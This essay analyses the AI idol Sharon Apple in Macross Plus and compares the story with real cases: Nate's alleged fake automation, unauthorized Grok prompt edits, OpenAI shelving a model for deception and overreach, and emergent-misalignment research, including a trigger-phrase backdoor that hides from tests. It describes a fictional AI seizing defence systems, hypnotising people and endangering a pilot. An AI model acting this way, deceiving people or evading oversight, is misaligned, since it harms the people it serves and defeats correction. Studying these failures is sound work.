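# Sharon Apple in Macross Plus: an unfinished AI, a hidden human and a secret chip

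## What is Macross Plus, and who made it?

*Macross Plus* is a Japanese animated science-fiction story released in four episodes between August 1994 and June 1995. It was an original video animation (OVA), a series sold on video instead of being broadcast first. Shōji Kawamori, one of the creators of the Macross franchise, devised the story, and a cinema version, the *Movie Edition*, followed later in 1995. The story's virtual idol, Sharon Apple, is an artificial intelligence who performs as a pop singer. She has no body, and audiences see her as a hologram. The public in her world believes she is a complete artificial mind.

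### The war before the story

*Macross Plus* is a sequel to *Super Dimension Fortress Macross*, the first series, which ran on Japanese television in 1982 and 1983. It told of a war between Earth and the Zentradi, a militaristic race of giants. Andrew Osmond (2023) explains in *Macross Plus* that a young singer, Lynn Minmay, performs during the war. Some of the Zentradi who hear her songs take to human culture and choose to shrink to human size and live among humans, and song helps to end the fighting.

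Kawamori told Osmond (2019), in *Shoji Kawamori*, that "the war being solved by song" was among his own contributions to the original series. He also recalled that some viewers could not accept a character singing in the middle of a war. The sequel keeps the idea that a song can move a whole population but gives the song to a machine, which Osmond calls a subversive twist.

Macross Plus is set in 2040, thirty years after the war. Humans and Zentradi live together across a network of colony planets. The SDF-1 Macross, the giant warship from the first series, still stands in Macross City on Earth. Most of the action takes place on Eden, the first planet humans emigrated to.

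### The people around Sharon

As Sharon's producer, Myung Fang Lone manages the star in public. She also secretly supplies the emotions that Sharon's unfinished program lacks. Myung once meant to be a singer herself and now insists that she has given up singing.

Marge Gueldoa, whose first name is also spelled Marje and Marj in English-language credits, is the lead scientist on the Sharon project. After two episodes, an Anime Cafe reviewer of *Macross Plus Part 2* was already asking what Marge was doing with Sharon behind Myung's back.

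Two test pilots on Eden grew up with Myung. Isamu Dyson is human, gifted and reckless. Guld Goa Bowman is half Zentradi and works to suppress his inherited fighting instincts. The three were once close, but the two men now hate each other. Myung's arrival on Eden with Sharon's tour brings all three together for the first time in seven years.

The story doesn't reveal the reason for the break until late. Seven years earlier, Guld sexually assaulted Myung in a jealous rage. He then repressed the memory, so for most of the story he does not know that he destroyed the friendship. SFE's *Macross Plus*, an entry in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, refers to the assault as a traumatic "accident", which is too mild a word. When Osmond asked in 2019 whether the scene had gone too far, Kawamori answered that he had made the OVA for people who had watched the first series and were by then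 ten years older, so he had not needed to worry about the content.

Myung mostly suppresses her own feelings. Osmond singles out a scene where she stands at a dark window and says she hates both Sharon's songs and her own. She slides to the floor, and the glass shows Sharon standing behind her. Myung has to draw on the feelings she suppresses, about singing and about both men, to provide the emotions for Sharon's performances.

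### Sharon's tour and Project Super Nova

Two technical programmes are running at the same time on Eden. The commercial one is Sharon, the most celebrated entertainer in the galaxy. Her company has brought her to Eden for a concert while it prepares a larger one on Earth.

Project Super Nova is a secret military contest to choose the next main fighter of the U.N. Spacy, the armed force of the world government. The aircraft are "variable fighters", jets that can change shape into walking robots, and the winner will replace the VF-11 Thunderbolt. Isamu flies the YF-19 for the manufacturer Shinsei Industries. Guld flies the YF-21 for its rival, General Galaxy, and controls it through a neural interface that links his nervous system directly to the machine. Kawamori's team modelled the contest on the American Advanced Tactical Fighter programme of the 1980s and named the Eden test centre New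 Edwards after Edwards Air Force Base in California.

Each programme therefore has a human being inside its machine. The military knows who is flying its prototypes. Sharon's fans know nothing about Myung.

The pilots turn the contest's test exercises into private fights, and Isamu ends up in hospital. The high command then cancels both prototypes, and Colonel Millard Johnson, who runs the test centre, has to announce the decision. The Ghost X-9, an unmanned fighter controlled by an AI, has made the contest pointless.

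Macross Compendium's *X-9*, an entry on a reference site for the franchise, gives the fullest account of the X-9's origin. Senior U.N. leaders under a General Gomez pushed the project forward in secret on Earth while the two manufacturers competed on Eden. Because the aircraft had no pilot to protect, the designers could make it lighter and let it manoeuvre up to its structural limits. Earlier Ghost drones had been only semi-autonomous, but the X-9 flies and fights entirely on its own. It carries five laser guns and a built-in launcher for 29 missiles. After good results in simulated combat, the leadership unofficially chose it as the next main fighter. They planned to unveil it in 2040, after the ceremony for the thirtieth anniversary of the war's end.

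According to the same entry, engineers adapted the X-9's AI, a "Sharon-type" intelligence, from data they had obtained from Sharon Apple. If so, the military based an autonomous weapon on an entertainment product that still needed a hidden human. Any argument that treats Sharon and the X-9 as one technology needs some care, because it relies on the Compendium, a reference work about the fictional world. The video-jacket text in The Anime Cafe's *Macross Plus OAV Episode 3* mentions only a new artificially intelligent aircraft, not where its intelligence came from.

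The same jacket text describes the cancellation as the government's "hidden agenda" coming into the open. The cancellation ends the pilots' work. Myung leaves for Earth, where Sharon will sing at the anniversary celebrations. Isamu steals the YF-19 with the help of Yang Neumann, a project engineer and keen hacker, and sets out to beat the X-9 drone himself. Guld goes after them in the YF-21. By then Sharon, the X-9 and all three former friends are in Macross City or on the way there.

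### The OVA and the Movie Edition

The story has two versions, which differ in plot as well as length. Macross Compendium's *Macross Plus* dates the four OVA episodes to 25 August 1994 and 1 January, 21 February and 25 June 1995, and lists each at 37 to 40 minutes. The *Movie Edition* runs for 115 minutes. It had a public preview on 27 August 1995, opened in Nagoya on 30 September and reached Tokyo and the rest of Japan on 7 October.

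About twenty minutes of the film are new animation. The other 95 minutes or so come from the OVA, which runs roughly two and a half hours, so the film omits around an hour of the series. It is still more than a digest, because it goes back to an earlier treatment of the story. The screenwriter, Keiko Nobumoto, first wrote *Macross Plus* as a single feature and only later divided it into episodes. The OVA was released first, but the film is closer to that original plan, so neither is obviously the true version.

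Viewers have compiled detailed comparisons on IMDb and Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias. The differences below are the most likely to affect an argument about the plot.

| | OVA | Movie Edition |
|---|---|---|
| How Isamu comes into the story | He disobeys orders in a battle with Zentradi rebels, and his superiors send him to Eden | He is already test-flying the YF-19 on Eden |
| How Isamu gets hurt | Guld shoots him with live ammunition during a brawl between the two prototypes | Guld forces Isamu's older VF-11 into the ground during a test flight of the YF-21 |
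| The call about a fire at Sharon's concert hall | Isamu sets off for the hall, but Guld has already taken Myung away | Isamu, in bed with a colleague, ignores the call |
| Officials' meeting about Guld after the injury | Included | Cut |
| Myung avoids a question about singing in Sharon's place | Not included | Added |
| Sharon's concert on Earth | Shorter | Longer, with a new song and footage of Sharon flying through the city |

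These lists are amateur work and disagree on some details. According to IMDb, Guld loads his own YF-21 with real bullets. According to Fandom, he loads them into Isamu's gun and then fires it at Isamu. Both lists describe the swap as deliberate and place the episode only in the OVA.

Anyone making a claim about the plot should therefore specify which version it is based on. The live ammunition, which might be cited as evidence that the military had lost control of its own tests, comes from the OVA. The officials' meeting about Guld is also from the OVA, so the film offers less evidence of how the authorities handled the matter. Myung's evasion about her singing comes from the film. The response to the fire also differs. In the series Isamu tries to help but is too far away, while in the film he fails Myung by choice. Osmond thinks the film-makers made this change deliberately, to scandalise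 viewers.

English dialogue needs similar caution. The fourth episode, the climax of Sharon's story, has two English dubs with different casts, and the American video releases of the *Movie Edition* had subtitles but no English dub.

### Who made it

Writers often treat Sharon as Kawamori's creation, with good reason. The official credits give the story concept to Kawamori and Studio Nue, the design studio behind the first series. Kawamori told Comics Beat in 2024 that he came up with the main story and overall plotline, then handed them to Nobumoto to develop the characters more fully. He particularly praised her dialogue.

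Nobumoto's share may be larger than Kawamori's account, given some thirty years later, suggests. According to the SFE entry, she conceived the work as a feature film. The entry traces its central love triangle to the flying melodramas of the Hollywood director Howard Hawks. According to All the Anime's obituary, *Keiko Nobumoto (1964-2021)*, Shinichirō Watanabe brought her onto the project, and she also wrote the novelisation. The two accounts fit together if Kawamori supplied the plot and Nobumoto turned it into a script and gave it its characters. Her sole credit for the screenplay supports that division.

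Sources disagree on who directed *Macross Plus*. The Compendium lists Watanabe as director and Kawamori as co-director, while the Anime Cafe's credits for episode 3 list them the other way round. Anime News Network's *Macross Plus Movie Edition* names Kawamori as chief director. So does an October 1995 Japanese book about the film, in an interview that Andrew Prowse translated for Zimmerit's *Skies, Planes, and Macross Plus*.

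By their own accounts, Watanabe ran the production and Kawamori had the final say. Kawamori told Comics Beat that he handled the story, the concept and the voice acting, while Watanabe took charge of the battles and the scenes of daily life and dealt with the studio from day to day. Kawamori was making a television series, *Macross 7*, at the same time, an overlap he called "grueling" in the 1995 interview. Watanabe recalled in Macross World's *Interview with director Shinichiro Watanabe during Anime Festival Asia* that they sometimes disagreed, and that he then followed Kawamori's opinion because Kawamori had belonged to the original Macross team.

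Other people created much of what the audience sees and hears of Sharon. Kōji Morimoto designed her concert scene. Links Corporation produced the computer graphics, which the film-makers combined with hand-drawn animation when few in the industry had tried it. Yoko Kanno wrote the music, which includes orchestral pieces recorded by members of the Israel Philharmonic, electronic club tracks, and songs in an invented Zentradi language. The lyrics of Sharon's songs are credited to Gabriela Robin, a pseudonym of Kanno's.

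"Kawamori's AI" is therefore shorthand for a joint work. Even Sharon's voice comes from several people. Mako Hyōdō speaks her lines, and a group of singers performs her songs. One of them, Akino Arai, sings "Idol Talk", "The Borderline" and "Wanna Be an Angel" for Sharon, as well as Myung's ballad, "Voices". Sharon and Myung, the human hidden behind her, share a singer, whether the producers chose Arai for both parts to make a point or simply because she was available.

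## How did Sharon Apple work, and what did the secret chip change?

Sharon Apple is a computer, and her producers don't hide it. When she appears in public without her hologram, fans see a black box with a red optical sensor where a face would be, according to a character list on Fandom. In episode 1, Myung leads Sharon out for a broadcast before the Eden concert, which Guld watches from the mess hall at the test centre. On the red carpet, the box sits on a mannequin in a dress. *‘Macross Plus’ Is an Ultra-Romantic Classic That Refuses to Age* likens the box to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

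On stage, Sharon appears as a hologram. Her hair instantly changes colour, length and style to suit the mood of a song, and her skin is an unnatural white. People in the stadium can see through the image, which splits into dozens of copies that float around them. *World Building and Future Pop*, Zimmerit's essay on her music, treats this open artificiality as the most forward-looking thing about her.

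Sharon's handlers also track the audience's emotional state during the show, and the reviewer who mentions HAL credits her with an "uncanny ability" to tune into it. Some of her power over a crowd therefore predates the chip. Outright mind control seems to come later. TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, dates it to the point when Sharon is "fully unleashed" and adds that the story never really explains how it works.

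### Myung's link to the machine

According to *Her Master's Voice*, a Black Gate article on virtual idols, Sharon's fans know she is artificial and embrace it, but her producers lie when they claim she has real emotions.

During a concert, Myung works from the control room, linked to Sharon's system, which draws on Myung's brainwaves. The best evidence for this comes from Myung herself, who reveals the arrangement in episode 3, as The Anime Cafe's *Macross Plus Part 3* recounts.

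It is less clear how much else Myung does. Fandom's page on her describes her using her brainwaves to control Sharon at concerts, and The Anime Cafe calls Sharon a "puppet" under her guidance. Osmond instead claims that Sharon's makers created her from Myung's brainwaves. According to Opus' *Macross Plus at 25* (2020), Nobumoto's 1996 prequel novel covers Sharon's development and also gives Myung a role in her creation, making Myung's music instrumental to Sharon's "birth".

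In the ending, Sharon is still attached to Isamu even though she no longer needs Myung. If Myung had supplied only a live signal, Sharon should have had no feelings whenever the link was closed. So either her makers had used Myung's mind as a pattern, or the machine had kept some of what it received during concerts.

Yang, a teenager and keen fan of Sharon's, comes close to discovering the secret in episode 2, when he hacks into her system from his seat at the Eden concert to steal her AI. He gets everything except the emotion program, not realising that it doesn't exist. According to TV Tropes, the hack also breaks Myung's concentration and lets Sharon see Isamu, who is in the audience, for the first time. If so, Sharon's performance depended on Myung's ability to concentrate.

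The arrangement does Myung serious harm. SFE describes her as "emotionally hollowed out and voiceless", and Opus sees her as little more than a shell who has given up her voice, emotions and even agency for a hologram. In the scene at the dark window, she says she hates Sharon's songs and her own, and ends with "I want to disappear". The job isn't the only cause of her misery, though. Opus links the end of her own singing career to Guld's assault and the loss of her friends, which came before her work with Sharon.

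### The call in episode 2

After the Eden concert, both pilots receive a message that Myung is in danger at the concert hall, which is on fire. Guld gets there in time to rescue her but Isamu does not, which makes their rivalry worse. Fiction-TV's episode guide describes the warning as a "computer transmitted message" and names no sender. One of The Anime Cafe's reviewers finished the episode wondering who had set the fire and why.

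Two fan-written accounts attribute the warning to Sharon, so she probably sent the message. In the Fandom character list, she causes the fire and then warns the two men to see how they react. TV Tropes describes the call as part of a complicated scheme involving all three friends, but does not mention who lit the fire. The more serious claim, that she put Myung's life at risk to test the pilots, therefore has weaker support.

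In the OVA, Marge completes the deal for Sharon's missing part in episode 3, after the fire and the brawl that puts Isamu in hospital. This suggests that the chip did not cause the fire, although the Fandom list implies that it did by mentioning the chip first. In TheTVDB's English synopsis of that episode, Sharon becomes self-aware "for the very first time" on the eve of her concert on Earth.

If Sharon made the call, she was already acting on her own initiative while her producer still had to supply her emotions. She would have taken an interest in two men who mattered to Myung, found a way to contact them and used an emergency to learn something about them. In that case, the chip can't be the only cause of what she does later. It seems more to have removed a limit on something that had already begun. Anime News Network's *The Anime Backlog* (2024) describes a similarly gradual change,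 in which Myung's distress over Isamu and Guld starts to influence Sharon's own choices as she tries to become fully sentient.

Marge may have altered Sharon before he obtained the chip, since he was already doing something with her behind Myung's back in episode 2. In that case, the call would be a result of earlier tampering, but Sharon would still have shown signs of independence before the chip went in, and Marge would still have gone ahead despite them.

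Opus finds that the OVA prepares viewers for Sharon's growing intelligence better than the *Movie Edition* does, so people who know only the film may find her change more abrupt.

### What Marge installed, and why

Marge (a male character) secretly fits Sharon with the bio-neural chip, which gives her emotions and a will of her own, so she can perform without Myung. SFE describes the result as "true autonomous consciousness", and Absolute Anime's *Anime Profile* describes it as self-consciousness. Neither explains how a chip could produce it. Zimmerit's essay calls the device "a magical black box" that simply makes Sharon conscious.

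Sources describe the part differently. The Anime Cafe calls it the final missing piece in Sharon's programming, Black Gate an upgrade of her system, and the listing site Animania "an unstable and illegal AI technique". SFE, TV Tropes, Absolute Anime and Fandom all call it a chip. A physical chip is the best reading, because a chip can carry the function that a program lacks, and "technique" is probably just loose wording.

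The sources disagree more seriously about whether anyone installed anything at all. In the synopsis for Apple TV's *Episode 4*, Sharon "has discovered how to become an autonomous creature", apparently by herself. In the DVD blurb in Anime News Network's *Macross Plus Movie Edition (Sub.DVD)* (2001), Myung's confused emotions overwhelm Sharon and cause the crisis. In TheTVDB's French synopsis, the program that governs Sharon simply comes to life.

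All three are short promotional texts, and mentioning the chip would have given away a plot twist. The Apple TV synopsis also wrongly calls Myung the woman who created Sharon. Marge's deal in episode 3 is part of the plot itself, and it confirms the chip explanation. The promotional texts may still be partly right, because Sharon's early initiative and Myung's emotions both contribute to what happens, but the chip makes them dangerous.

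It is unclear which law made the chip illegal. The closest thing to a reason is Animania's word "unstable", which suggests that the authorities knew the technology was unsafe. According to TV Tropes, the chip was "military-produced". If that is correct, some part of the armed forces was making an illegal component, but only fan-written sources support the claim.

Marge must have installed the chip between the deal in episode 3 and the eve of the Earth concert, when Sharon becomes self-aware. Besides Marge, only the supplier certainly knew about it. According to the Anime Cafe's summary, Myung and the rest of Sharon's crew didn't know about the deal. According to Fandom, Marge acted against the wishes of others on the project, which implies that they had at least discussed such a step and opposed it. Both accounts can be true if his colleagues rejected the idea and didn't know that he had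 carried it out.

Black Gate presents Marge's upgrade as an ill-fated attempt to make up for the shortcomings of Sharon's AI. TV Tropes gives him a larger ambition: he has no interest in music, wants to be the first to make a true AI, and hopes to show a fully independent Sharon to the human race. An Anime Cafe reviewer also thought he wanted to remove all human intervention from Sharon, and compared this with the military's plan to remove pilots from combat. The larger ambition explains his behaviour better, because Sharon was already a huge success with Myung's help and there was no commercial need to break the law.

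### The concert on Earth

The anniversary concert, in Macross City's Atlantis Dome, is Sharon's first as a self-aware performer and her first without Myung's guidance. She puts thousands of people in the audience into a trance, and the effect spreads to the whole city.

She also takes over the city's defences. According to The Anime Cafe's summary of episode 4, her computer network seizes the intelligence network of the SDF-1 Macross while her performance entrances the population, and she then gains control of the entire defence system. According to Fandom, she hacks into the warship and the Ghost X-9. She hypnotises the Macross's staff as well as her audience, so nobody in the city can stop her by the time the pilots arrive from Eden.

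Sharon then traps Myung inside the SDF-1. The distributor's jacket text, quoted in The Anime Cafe's *Macross Plus OAV Episode 4*, says Sharon absorbs Myung's thoughts and twists them "in a terrifying fashion". Before the chip was installed, Sharon took from Myung only what a performance required, with her cooperation, but now she takes whatever she wants while holding Myung captive.

### What Sharon wants with Isamu

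Sharon tells her captive that she loves Isamu and intends to give him "the ultimate thrill", the excitement he has been looking for all his life as a pilot. She believes he can feel it only on the border between life and death. Fandom interprets this as a plan to kill him. TV Tropes emphasizes the thrill and treats the danger as the means to it, though Isamu would probably die under either interpretation.

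Sharon's love comes from Myung. The Zimmerit essay makes the strongest claim, that Sharon simply is Myung, down to her music and her love for Isamu. Opus describes Sharon as falling for both pilots and voicing the conflicting emotions Myung has repressed for years. According to Fandom, Sharon's actions also reveal that Myung loves Guld but loves Isamu more, which she has avoided admitting.

Myung's feelings explain whom Sharon cares about, but they don't fully explain Sharon's plan, because Myung shows no wish to put Isamu in mortal danger. The idea of giving him a thrill seems to come from his own behavior. He takes absurd risks in the air, and ordinary combat has begun to bore him. Sharon combines Myung's love with a very literal reading of what Isamu enjoys, and by then she has a warship she can use to act on it.

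Opus describes Sharon's plans as extending to all of humanity, and SFE describes megalomania. The trance over Macross City partly supports these readings, but she directs her most deliberate violence at the pilots, especially Isamu.

### The attacks and Sharon's destruction

Sharon turns Earth's space defences on Isamu and Yang in the YF-19 and on Guld behind them, but both aircraft get through. Isamu and Guld then fight each other. Guld fires a mass of missiles, and when he believes he has killed Isamu, his memory of assaulting Myung returns. Isamu has survived by cutting his engines and gliding, and the two reconcile.

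Sharon sends the Ghost X-9 after them. Guld takes it on alone so that Isamu can go to Myung. He can barely keep up, so he switches off the YF-21's safety limits to match the pilotless drone. The acceleration crushes him, and he destroys the X-9 by flying into it.

Meanwhile the SDF-1's guns fire on Isamu. Sharon gets into the YF-19 and hypnotises Yang, who shoots at Isamu inside the aircraft but hits only his helmet. Isamu ejects him. Sharon's voice then puts Isamu into a trance, and the YF-19 begins to fall. The hypnosis she uses on crowds works just as well on him, and it brings him close to death, as she wanted.

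Myung, the hidden source of Sharon's emotions, had told everyone that she no longer sang. After she frees herself, her singing breaks Sharon's hold on Isamu and wakes him just before he crashes. He then flies through the warship's fire and destroys the central computer, which ends both Sharon and her control.

The *Movie Edition* gives Sharon a gentler end, according to TV Tropes. As her damaged hardware short-circuits, she asks what she did wrong, since she loved Isamu and only wanted to grant his wish. Myung holds what is left of the machine and sadly explains the mistake, then admits she had been doing the same thing. Sharon dies without understanding why her plan was harmful.

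### Marge's fate and the ban on AI

Marge jumps from the SDF-1 during the crisis. TV Tropes is the source for this, and its contributors leave open whether he died.

Plot summaries often state that the government banned all AI development after the incident and allowed Project Super Nova to continue. TV Tropes gives a weaker version, in which the government placed "extremely harsh restrictions" on AI research and kept Ghost drones from becoming the main fighters of the U.N. Spacy. A production model of Isamu's aircraft, the VF-19, entered service in small numbers because few pilots could handle it. Severe restrictions fit the rest of the franchise better than a permanent ban, since later Macross sequels show AI-operated machines working alongside human pilots, according to SFE.

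## Does the story show secrecy, rushed deployment and makers who did not understand their system?

The restrictions that follow the disaster in *Macross Plus* treat AI itself as the problem. In another reading, the people who built Sharon are to blame because they kept dangerous secrets, put her on stage too early and didn't understand what they had made. The plot supports the claim about secrecy well and the claim about poor understanding fairly well, but it contains little evidence that they put her on stage too early.

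### The project hides Myung's role

Companies keep many harmless secrets, so secrecy counts as a failing here only if someone hides a fact that other people needed to make a decision.

The Sharon project hides the fact that a human supplies its star's emotions. According to TV Tropes, emotion was the one part of the human mind that the AI team could not emulate. The lie covers up this technical failure, and it fools even Yang when he hacks into Sharon's system.

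It is harder to show that this secret helped cause the disaster. Myung suffers from the arrangement, but the audience on Eden still gets the show it expected. The secret matters more once Marge installs the chip. The public already believed that Sharon was a complete mind, so a Sharon with real feelings would have looked like the same product, and nobody outside the project had reason to ask what would happen if someone completed her.

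American prosecutors alleged a similar deception at Nate, a shopping app, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, an April 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. They said its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any retail website. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it could never complete purchases consistently. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand, and the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Saniger raised more than $40 million.

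The alleged methods of concealment are more detailed than anything in the story. According to the prosecutors, Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees that the figure was a trade secret. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the government's case also alleges that Saniger claimed success rates of 93% to 97% and that the company prioritized investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly for them.

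These remain allegations. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported Saniger's plea that December. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel said the criminal case and a parallel civil suit were both in their early stages, with a status conference in the criminal case due on 5 November. The firm called it the first case over AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so the courts have not yet tested how far the law reaches.

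Nate's case also differs from Sharon's. Nate's contractors allegedly did the whole job, while Sharon's computer produces the images and much of the performance and lacks only emotion. The alleged victims at Nate were investors who lost money, while Sharon's fans were misled about an artist they enjoyed. Nate does show that a company can have a strong motive to pass off human work as AI, but nothing in the case matches Marge's later decision to make the false claim true.

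### Marge hides the chip

The second secret is much more dangerous, and Marge keeps it from his colleagues as well as the authorities. If Fandom's character list is right, some colleagues had already opposed the idea. If they had known he had gone ahead, they could have removed the chip, called off the concert or reported him. Marge's secrecy kept them from doing so, which makes secrecy the best-supported of the three claims.

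Secrecy explains why nobody stopped the final change, but it doesn't explain everything. The call about the fire on Eden, which probably came from Sharon, happened before the chip was installed. Her makers could have investigated the call without knowing about the plan for the chip, so the project may also have missed a visible warning.

In May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disclosed an unapproved change to a working AI system. Its chatbot, Grok, had begun bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X. According to the company's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's message, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday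 (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made it.

xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented," the company said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could inspect them.

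It was also the second such incident in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder also blamed that incident on an employee who had made an unapproved change.

As in the story, one person with access could alter a system the public was already using, and the organisation's rules did not prevent it. But the evidence comes mostly from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an individual. The company's statement did not name the employee or explain the motive.

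The changes also differ in how easily people could notice and undo them. The change to Grok was in its prompt, which is text, so xAI could restore the old version as soon as it found the problem. Grok's odd replies were public, and thousands of people could notice them within hours. Marge changes Sharon's hardware, and the first public sign of it is a concert that puts the audience into a trance. By the time anyone could complain, Sharon controls the people who might have acted.

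### Was Sharon's deployment rushed?

To show that haste caused the disaster, the story would need a deadline, a skipped check, and a link between the two. *Macross Plus* has the deadline, because Sharon's concert on Earth celebrates an anniversary with a fixed date. According to TheTVDB's synopsis, she becomes self-aware on the eve of the concert, but that timing doesn't by itself show that Marge rushed to finish her.

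But the synopsis doesn't connect that date to Marge's decision. In the scenes that reviewers and fan guides describe, no employer hurries him and nobody drops a test to save time. The concert didn't depend on the chip either. Sharon had just performed successfully on Eden with Myung in the control room, and Myung could have done the same job on Earth.

According to TV Tropes, Marge wanted to be the first to make a true AI. That ambition could have put him under time pressure, since somebody else might get there sooner, but no rival team appears in the story, and his ambition would have been just as strong without a scheduled concert.

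Sharon does go on stage unfinished. That alone isn't reckless deployment, because her makers know what is missing and have Myung supply it. The arrangement is dishonest and wears Myung down, but it also keeps a human involved in every performance. The catastrophe comes after Marge makes Myung unnecessary, so the unfinished Sharon was, if anything, safer.

The Ghost X-9, the military's unmanned fighter, is a more likely case of rushed deployment. Its backers chose it based on simulations, with a ceremony approaching. The piloted YF-19, by contrast, had gone through six test pilots before Isamu, according to TV Tropes, which doesn't specify whether they crashed, were injured or quit.

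Even so, nothing in the story shows that the military cancelled a flight test of the X-9 to meet the date. The aircraft becomes dangerous because Sharon takes it over, and more flying hours might not have exposed that weakness. Rushed deployment is therefore the weakest of the three claims, and it depends on an assumption about Marge's timetable that isn't in the plot.

A decision plausibly linked to a deadline, like the one in the Nate indictment, would have made the case. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, in about the autumn of 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached, Saniger told his engineers to build the simple automated "bots" that he had assured investors the company did not use.

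In contrast, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Tests for such behaviour are called alignment tests because they check whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

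OpenAI was under commercial pressure to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two further models the week before. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help, which is also what Marge wanted from Sharon. OpenAI still gave up the October date when the model failed a check.

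This is one decision, and the public knows about it largely through OpenAI. It doesn't show how the company treats less obvious failures, or whether its tests catch most of them. Cancelling a launch also doesn't delete the model. Jain acknowledged this when she told reporters that development had to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or in users' hands. Sharon's case supports her point, because the chip was dangerous from the moment Marge installed it, before any audience saw the result.

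### Did her makers understand her?

Makers count here as not understanding their system only if they changed it and failed to predict what the change would do. Gaps in theory are not enough, because every engineer has them.

Sharon's makers seem not to have known how much of Myung the machine had absorbed. Nobody on the project planned for a pop star who was attached to a test pilot. Marge then added a part from an outside supplier to a system that already had this attachment, which nobody had examined.

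Sharon's takeover of the city and her plan for Isamu went far beyond the gap Marge was trying to fill, and neither helped him show off a successful AI.

Two points weaken the claim that Sharon's makers did not understand their system. Marge wanted Sharon to become independent and she did, so he correctly predicted the most important effect, though not how she would use her freedom. Other people may also have understood the danger better than he did, since some of his colleagues apparently opposed the change and lawmakers had already banned the chip. So it was mainly Marge who failed to predict what would happen, and he may not have cared enough about the risks to think them through. His jump from the SDF-1 doesn't settle the question, because it could reflect guilt, despair or Sharon's hypnosis.

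The closest research parallel is an experiment by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, published in 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the place of AI in society.

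The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice and praise for Nazi leaders. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was around 6%.

Two comparison models helped narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code and did not become misaligned. The other was trained on the same kind of flawed code, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. It did not become broadly misaligned either, so the flawed code alone was not enough. The misalignment seems to have come from examples in which an assistant quietly harmed the person it was supposed to help.

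The team had found the effect by accident. Before publishing, it showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. This is good evidence that the effect was not predicted, because the researchers were specialists and had no reason to hide what they expected.

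The team's follow-up, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. It reported the effect across several advanced models and more than one set of examples, with misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

In July 2025, two months after xAI had promised closer review of prompt changes, its chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and the company removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that recent changes appeared to have encouraged the toxic output. He added that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". Reviewing prompt changes offers little protection if the reviewers cannot tell what a change will do.

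Both examples fit the general pattern of Marge's mistake, in which a limited change has much wider effects, but they don't support the story's mechanism. A single chip immediately gives Sharon a will, and no real system is known to work that way. Betley's models changed through training on thousands of examples, and even then most of their answers stayed normal. They produced harmful text in response to questions, but they did not acquire a lasting purpose and set out to pursue it.

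The real change was also easier to undo. OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's good behaviour. In *Macross Plus*, Isamu has to destroy the central computer. The story believably shows makers misjudging a change, but it is a poor guide to how an AI might develop its own goals.

### The chip was already illegal

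The law in *Macross Plus* already banned the chip before the story began. Marge broke that law, and nobody found out in time. The severe restrictions that the government adds afterwards would not have solved this failure of detection unless someone had also enforced them, because a scientist who ignores one ban can ignore a broader one.

The authorities might have caught him by tracing the supplier, a colleague by noticing the new part, or the concert's organisers by asking why Myung was no longer needed in the control room. Testing Sharon's behaviour might have been less reliable. In another of Betley's experiments, the model became misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger phrase, so it would have looked safe in tests without the phrase. Sharon, too, might have passed a rehearsal that gave her no access to Isamu or to the city's defences.

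California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this problem in real companies. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report serious risks.

Incident reports would have come too late for Macross City, because the first unmistakable incident was the takeover. Whistleblower protection might have helped if the colleagues who opposed the chip had suspected that Marge was going ahead with it. If he hid it from them completely, they had nothing to report, and only an inspection of Sharon's hardware before the concert would have found the chip.

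## What have Kawamori and the critics said the story is about?

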